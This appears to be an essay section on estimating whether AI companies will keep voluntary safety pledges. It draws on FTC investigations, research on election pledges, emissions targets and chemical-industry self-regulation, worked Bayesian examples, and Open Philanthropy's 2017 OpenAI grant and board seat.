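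For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order that forbids the company to repeat it, and can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. States have similar laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, partly by alleging deceptive practices.

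An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies. On 14 October, the FTC served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for information. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the FTC wants documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and that it is investigating whether the companies are breaking federal law by putting consumers at risk. The demands don't accuse either company of breaking the law.

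The documents that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects could be more useful than any fine. An evaluator embedded in a company sees what the company agreed to show, but the FTC can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. The public may have to wait to see them, though, because the FTC generally keeps them confidential unless it brings a case.

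## Turn the evidence into a probability and decide how far to rely on it

A laboratory that has to decide this spring whether to hire can't wait for an investigation to finish. It has to use the evidence it has to estimate how likely the donor is to pay. The estimate will be rough, but it is worth writing down as a number, because "probably" can mean anything from 55% to 95%.

The usual starting point is a base rate, the share of comparable pledges that their makers kept. AI developers haven't yet made enough comparable pledges to give a good one. Wang and colleagues' scores, which average roughly half, measure what companies disclosed rather than whether they kept their pledges. But researchers have counted kept and broken promises in politics and other industries.

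### Election promises

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. It counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later gather evidence on whether the party had done what it said. A promise of "fair treatment for all" didn't qualify, but "we support" followed by a specific policy did.

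The accepted manuscript of Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) gives detailed figures for 54 election campaigns. Parties that went on to govern kept 59% of their pledges at least in part (5,044 of 8,547). This is better than most people expect. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that politicians try to keep their promises.

How often parties keep their pledges depends heavily on what they promised and whether they governed alone. Parties kept 89% of their pledges to leave something as it was, but 56% of their pledges to change something. Single-party governments kept 86% of their pledges in Britain and 87% in Sweden, where parties in a majority coalition kept 68%.

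An AI company can publish a report without anyone else's agreement, much as a party governing alone can carry out its pledges. A pledge that depends on what competitors do is more like a coalition's, so an assessor should start with a lower probability. The 59% is also on the high side, because it counts partly kept pledges as kept and includes things that would have happened anyway. In Germany, for example, even the opposition parties' pledges came true at least in part 45% of the time.

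### Emissions targets

Corporate climate targets more closely resemble pledges to AI safety, because companies set them voluntarily and mostly report on themselves. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies whose targets fell due in 2020. They used the companies' own disclosures to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought.

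Of these companies, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them and 320 never disclosed the outcome. The success rate is 88% if the 320 are left out and 61% if they all count as failures. Jiang and colleagues could work out the undisclosed outcomes from other disclosures where the target was for an absolute amount of emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed. If the same proportion holds for all 320, about 72% of the companies met their targets.

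Announcing targets improved companies' media coverage and environmental ratings, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors, ratings agencies or the press when companies missed them. Journalists reported on only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure themselves. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell by 4% to 6% relative to what the market would predict in the days around the coverage. Two cases prove little, but they gave other companies a reason not to admit failure.

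The same incentives exist in AI, where a pledge makes headlines and hardly anybody checks on it three years later. But 72% is probably too high for pledges of restraint, because cutting energy use can save a company money, whereas holding back a finished model loses sales. Later climate targets may also turn out worse than those of 2020. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a target in 2025 and that many targets are at risk.

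### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the nearest precedent for a joint declaration like the White House accord. The industry's American trade association set it up in 1989, after public opinion of chemical companies had collapsed following disasters such as the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and faced no outside check. At the time of the first major study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

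That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members, though the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between companies. The safest reading is that joining didn't speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that the programme did not cause.

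A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method put the number prevented at only 0.66. One possible explanation for the different effects on pollution and accidents is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies should be better at keeping promises to prevent the theft of their models than promises whose benefits go mostly to other people.

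The industry replied, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the codes and added a security programme with outside verification. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks. But checks alone may not be enough. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents from the outside certification that Responsible Care made compulsory in 2005.

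These studies can't supply a starting probability because they don't give the percentage of promises kept. But they show that an assessor shouldn't raise an estimate much just because a company has signed a joint code, since the companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from signing. The chemical industry is an imperfect comparison for AI, partly because six AI companies can watch each other more easily than 160 chemical companies could. Chemical companies also had to report their emissions to the government, while nobody publishes equivalent figures for AI.

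For a dated pledge within a company's own control, a reasonable starting probability is around 60%. It should be higher, perhaps 80% or 90%, for a promise to continue something the company already does, and lower for a promise to give up revenue or a lead over competitors.

### From a base rate to a judgement about sincerity

A base rate measures how often people keep pledges, and so how reliable they are. To learn about a company's sincerity from its actions, an assessor also has to estimate how often sincere companies and insincere companies would act the same way. Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability, combines these estimates.

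Suppose an assessor thinks a company is 60% likely to be sincere in its pledges. The assessor also thinks that sincere companies keep a costly pledge 70% of the time and insincere ones 20%. All three numbers are illustrative. Imagine 100 such companies, each with one costly pledge:

| | Keep it | Break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Insincere | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

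If the company broke its pledge, it is one of the 50 in the second column, of which 18 were sincere, so the probability that it was sincere falls from 60% to 36%. The chance that it will keep its next comparable pledge falls from 50% to 38% (36% × 70% + 64% × 20%). If it kept its pledge, it is one of the 50 in the first column, of which 42 were sincere, so the probability that it was sincere rises to 84%, and the chance that it will keep the next pledge rises to 62%.

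A cheap pledge tells the assessor much less. If sincere companies keep it 90% of the time and insincere ones 80%, keeping it raises sincerity only from 60% to 63%. (This is the condition for a costly signal again, in numbers: what matters is the gap between the two rates.)

Different inputs can change the answer a lot. Each row below changes the original example in the way described and leaves everything else alone.

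| Inputs | Sincere, if it kept the pledge | Sincere, if it broke the pledge | Keeps the next one after breaking this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 84% | 36% | 38% |
| Start at 40% sincere | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Start at 80% sincere | 93% | 60% | 50% |
| Sincere companies keep 90% | 87% | 16% | 31% |
| Sincere companies keep 40% | 75% | 53% | 31% |
| Insincere companies keep 50% | 68% | 47% | 59% |
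| Cheap pledge (90% and 80%) | 63% | 43% | 84% |

After one broken pledge, the probability of sincerity ranges from 16% to 60%. Two people can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about its honesty, and they can use the table to find out why. If one thinks that even a sincere company would usually fail to keep such a difficult pledge, a failure is weak evidence of what the company intended. But relying on the next pledge is still a bad idea, because it has only a 31% chance of being kept.

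An assessor can check the inputs against the base rate, the share of costly pledges that companies keep. The original example implies that this share is half. An assessor who thinks it is 60% and accepts the 70% and 20% has to start with an 80% probability that the company is sincere. If the assessor thinks 80% is too high, one of the other numbers has to change.

Outsiders often can't be certain whether a company broke its pledge. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that OpenAI broke its promise of 20% of its computing power. Using the original inputs, the probability that the promise was sincere is (80% × 36%) + (20% × 84%), or about 46%. That is lower than 60%, but still far too high to conclude that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

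Bayes' rule also works for evidence other than outcomes. If 80% of sincere companies would have set a budget by the day they announced a pledge, and only 30% of insincere ones would, then finding a budget raises a 60% probability of sincerity to 80%, and finding none lowers it to 30%. An embedded evaluator could check for a budget in an afternoon, years before the pledge falls due.

### Errors that are easy to make

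Google had made three earlier promises that covered the model card it failed to publish with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting these as three broken pledges would lower the probability of sincerity from 60% to 7%. But the promises were much the same and Google was late only once, so with these inputs the probability should fall to 36% at worst. Thomson and colleagues had a similar problem when several governing parties made the same pledge, and they counted it once in their main analysis. Similarly, ten news articles that all rely on the same anonymous source are one piece of evidence.

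Kept pledges can mislead in the same way. If a company publishes four routine reports on time, each shows only that it can publish routine reports, so the fourth adds almost no new evidence.

Old evidence also counts for less when the people or the rules change. Suppose a company broke a costly pledge under its last chief executive, and there is an even chance that her successor's intentions are unrelated to hers. The probability of sincerity is then 48%, halfway between 36%, which counts the broken pledge, and 60%, which ignores it. A new law mainly affects how often an insincere company keeps its word. If fines raise that rate from 20% to 50%, the company becomes more reliable, but a kept pledge is weaker evidence of its intentions than before. Someone assessing a safety framework in California should therefore give less weight to what companies did before January 2026, whether they kept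 their pledges or broke them.

It is hard to notice when we judge friends and rivals by different standards. Many people who work on AI safety have friends at Anthropic, and many distrust Sam Altman. This may tempt them to say that Anthropic changed its mind about pausing because the world changed, but that OpenAI withheld computing power because it never meant to provide it. The evidence does differ, since Anthropic built some of the safeguards it had promised while OpenAI's managers kept refusing their team's requests. But Anthropic also wrote that it had known some of its later safeguards would probably be impossible to achieve alone. An assessor who would treat that statement as a confession if OpenAI had made it should treat it as one from Anthropic too.

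In the election research, the researcher who knew each country gathered the evidence for a sample of 40 pledges and gave it to six colleagues without revealing a verdict. All seven then graded the pledges separately, and pairs of graders agreed 93% of the time on average. Two people assessing an AI company could likewise grade the same evidence separately, with the company's name removed, though they will often guess it. It would help if one of them disliked the company.

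Thomson and colleagues also mention research that found citizens who are cynical about politicians in general can often tell whether a party kept a specific promise, so judging one pledge at a time may be the best protection against prejudice.

### How much confidence is enough?

Once there is a probability, somebody has to decide what to do with it. Relying on a pledge is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

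probability kept × gain if kept > probability broken × loss if broken

This means that the probability of the pledge being kept has to exceed loss ÷ (gain + loss). Suppose a laboratory hires staff on the strength of a promised grant. It gains 3 if the money comes and loses 2 if it has to dismiss them, so the probability has to exceed 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. At the 50% in the original example, the laboratory gains 0.5 on average by hiring. If the donor has already broken one comparable pledge and the probability is 38%, it loses 0.1 on average.

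The same calculation gives other people very different thresholds. The gains and losses are again illustrative, and each person's are in their own units.

| Who relies on the pledge | What they do | Gain if kept | Loss if broken | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Joins a company because it promises to stop if its models become too dangerous | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Grantee | Hires before the money arrives | 3 | 2 | 40% |
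| Rival company | Delays its own model because a competitor has promised to delay | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Legislator | Drops a bill because companies have promised to do what it requires | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The employee can take the job even if the company has broken a pledge before, because she can resign and would lose only some time. An employee who would have to move her family across the world needs more confidence than that. The rival risks its position in the market. The legislator has the highest threshold because the public would bear the loss and because an unnecessary law does comparatively little harm in this example. Someone who thinks a bad law could cripple the industry would use different numbers and reach a lower threshold.

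No track record could satisfy the rival or the legislator in this example. Sincere companies keep costly pledges only 70% of the time, so even if both were certain that the company was sincere, the probability would be below the 75% the rival needs and the 90% the legislator needs. They need something that makes the company more likely to keep its word or reduces the harm if it doesn't. The legislator may therefore be right to pass the bill even if the company's executives mean what they say.

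### Relying on a pledge without trusting its maker

The simplest protection is to get some of the money in advance. If the donor pays half the new staff's costs up front, the laboratory's possible loss falls from 2 to 1 and its threshold from 40% to 25%, so it can hire even though the donor has broken a pledge before. Some FTX grantees had to return money they had already received, so the laboratory should also keep a reserve. Enough to pay everyone for three months would give the staff time to find other work.

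Companies that promise each other restraint can proceed in stages. Suppose two developers agree to delay their next models by three months. If one pauses and discovers only at the end that the other carried on, it could lose 15. If they instead extend the delay one month at a time, and an outsider checks both developers' training records before each extension, it would lose perhaps 5. That reduces its threshold from 75% to 50%. The stages don't help without the check, because neither side could tell whether the other had completed the last one.

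A legislator can pass the bill now and have it take effect in six months unless the companies meet certain tests by then. If that reduces the harm of a broken pledge from 9 to 2, the threshold drops from 90% to 67%. With the inputs in the original example, two costly pledges that were kept would be just enough to reach 67%.

Whoever relies on the pledge should set dates and observable results for such tests beforehand. The accord's six signatories have promised to have an auditor by 31 December 2026. A state legislator could announce now that she will reintroduce her bill if any of them can't name one in January 2027. She should also write down how likely she thinks that is, because after a year of recording such estimates she can check whether the things she called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

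Funders, employees and customers can also publish the conditions on which they would withdraw their support. But a threat that nobody carries out soon stops working, as the chemical association's unused policy of expelling persistent offenders suggests. The emissions study also suggests treating a company that hides an outcome more severely than one that admits a failure, since otherwise supporters will mostly punish honest companies.

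### A board seat in place of a guarantee

Some people who can't get a reliable pledge look for influence. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was already funding work on the risks of advanced AI, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. (He is the same Karnofsky who later led the revision of Anthropic's scaling policy.)

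Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) is unusually open about why the foundation made the grant. The case for it "hinges on" the partnership with OpenAI, and the money was a secondary benefit. The foundation thought OpenAI might be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It therefore needed much less confidence in OpenAI than a legislator would, and a 10% chance of making the company noticeably safer might have been enough to justify the grant.

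The grant had some of the protections described above. The foundation spread the payments over three years, planned an informal review each year and promised a deeper one before any renewal. But the tests were vague. The main question for renewal was whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks". A friendly reviewer could nearly always answer yes. The reviewers were also close to people they would review. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that he shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation.

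Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected at the time that OpenAI was getting the public support of a funder known for caring about safety, which was more valuable than the money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. A drawback of seeking influence this way is that outsiders may take the funder's presence on the board as assurance, even though the funder joined because it lacked that assurance itself.

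The seat's effect is hard to establish. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had discussed it with Karnofsky says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one director's influence is hard to demonstrate. The participant thinks that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised outside money and set up its for-profit arm sooner. Others weren't convinced and thought the money might have helped OpenAI achieve the success that attracted Microsoft. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat let the foundation help with governance at a crucial early stage. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but thought that OpenAI had also done good things.

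The clearest result came later and didn't last. Helen Toner, who had worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, replaced him on OpenAI's board when he stepped down in 2021, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. When she and other directors fired Altman in 2023, she said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* reports. She lost her seat when Altman returned.

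For $30 million, the foundation got about four years of access and advocacy, and a successor who shared its concerns. When the board used its greatest power over the company, that power proved weaker than it looked on paper. This doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake, since a grant with a small chance of success will usually fail. But a funder that wants more than access and advocacy should list specific events in the agreement that would lead it to stop and reconsider before paying the rest. OpenAI created its profit-making subsidiary in 2019, during the grant period. Open Philanthropy could have listed such a change in 2017, whether or not it would have objected to it.
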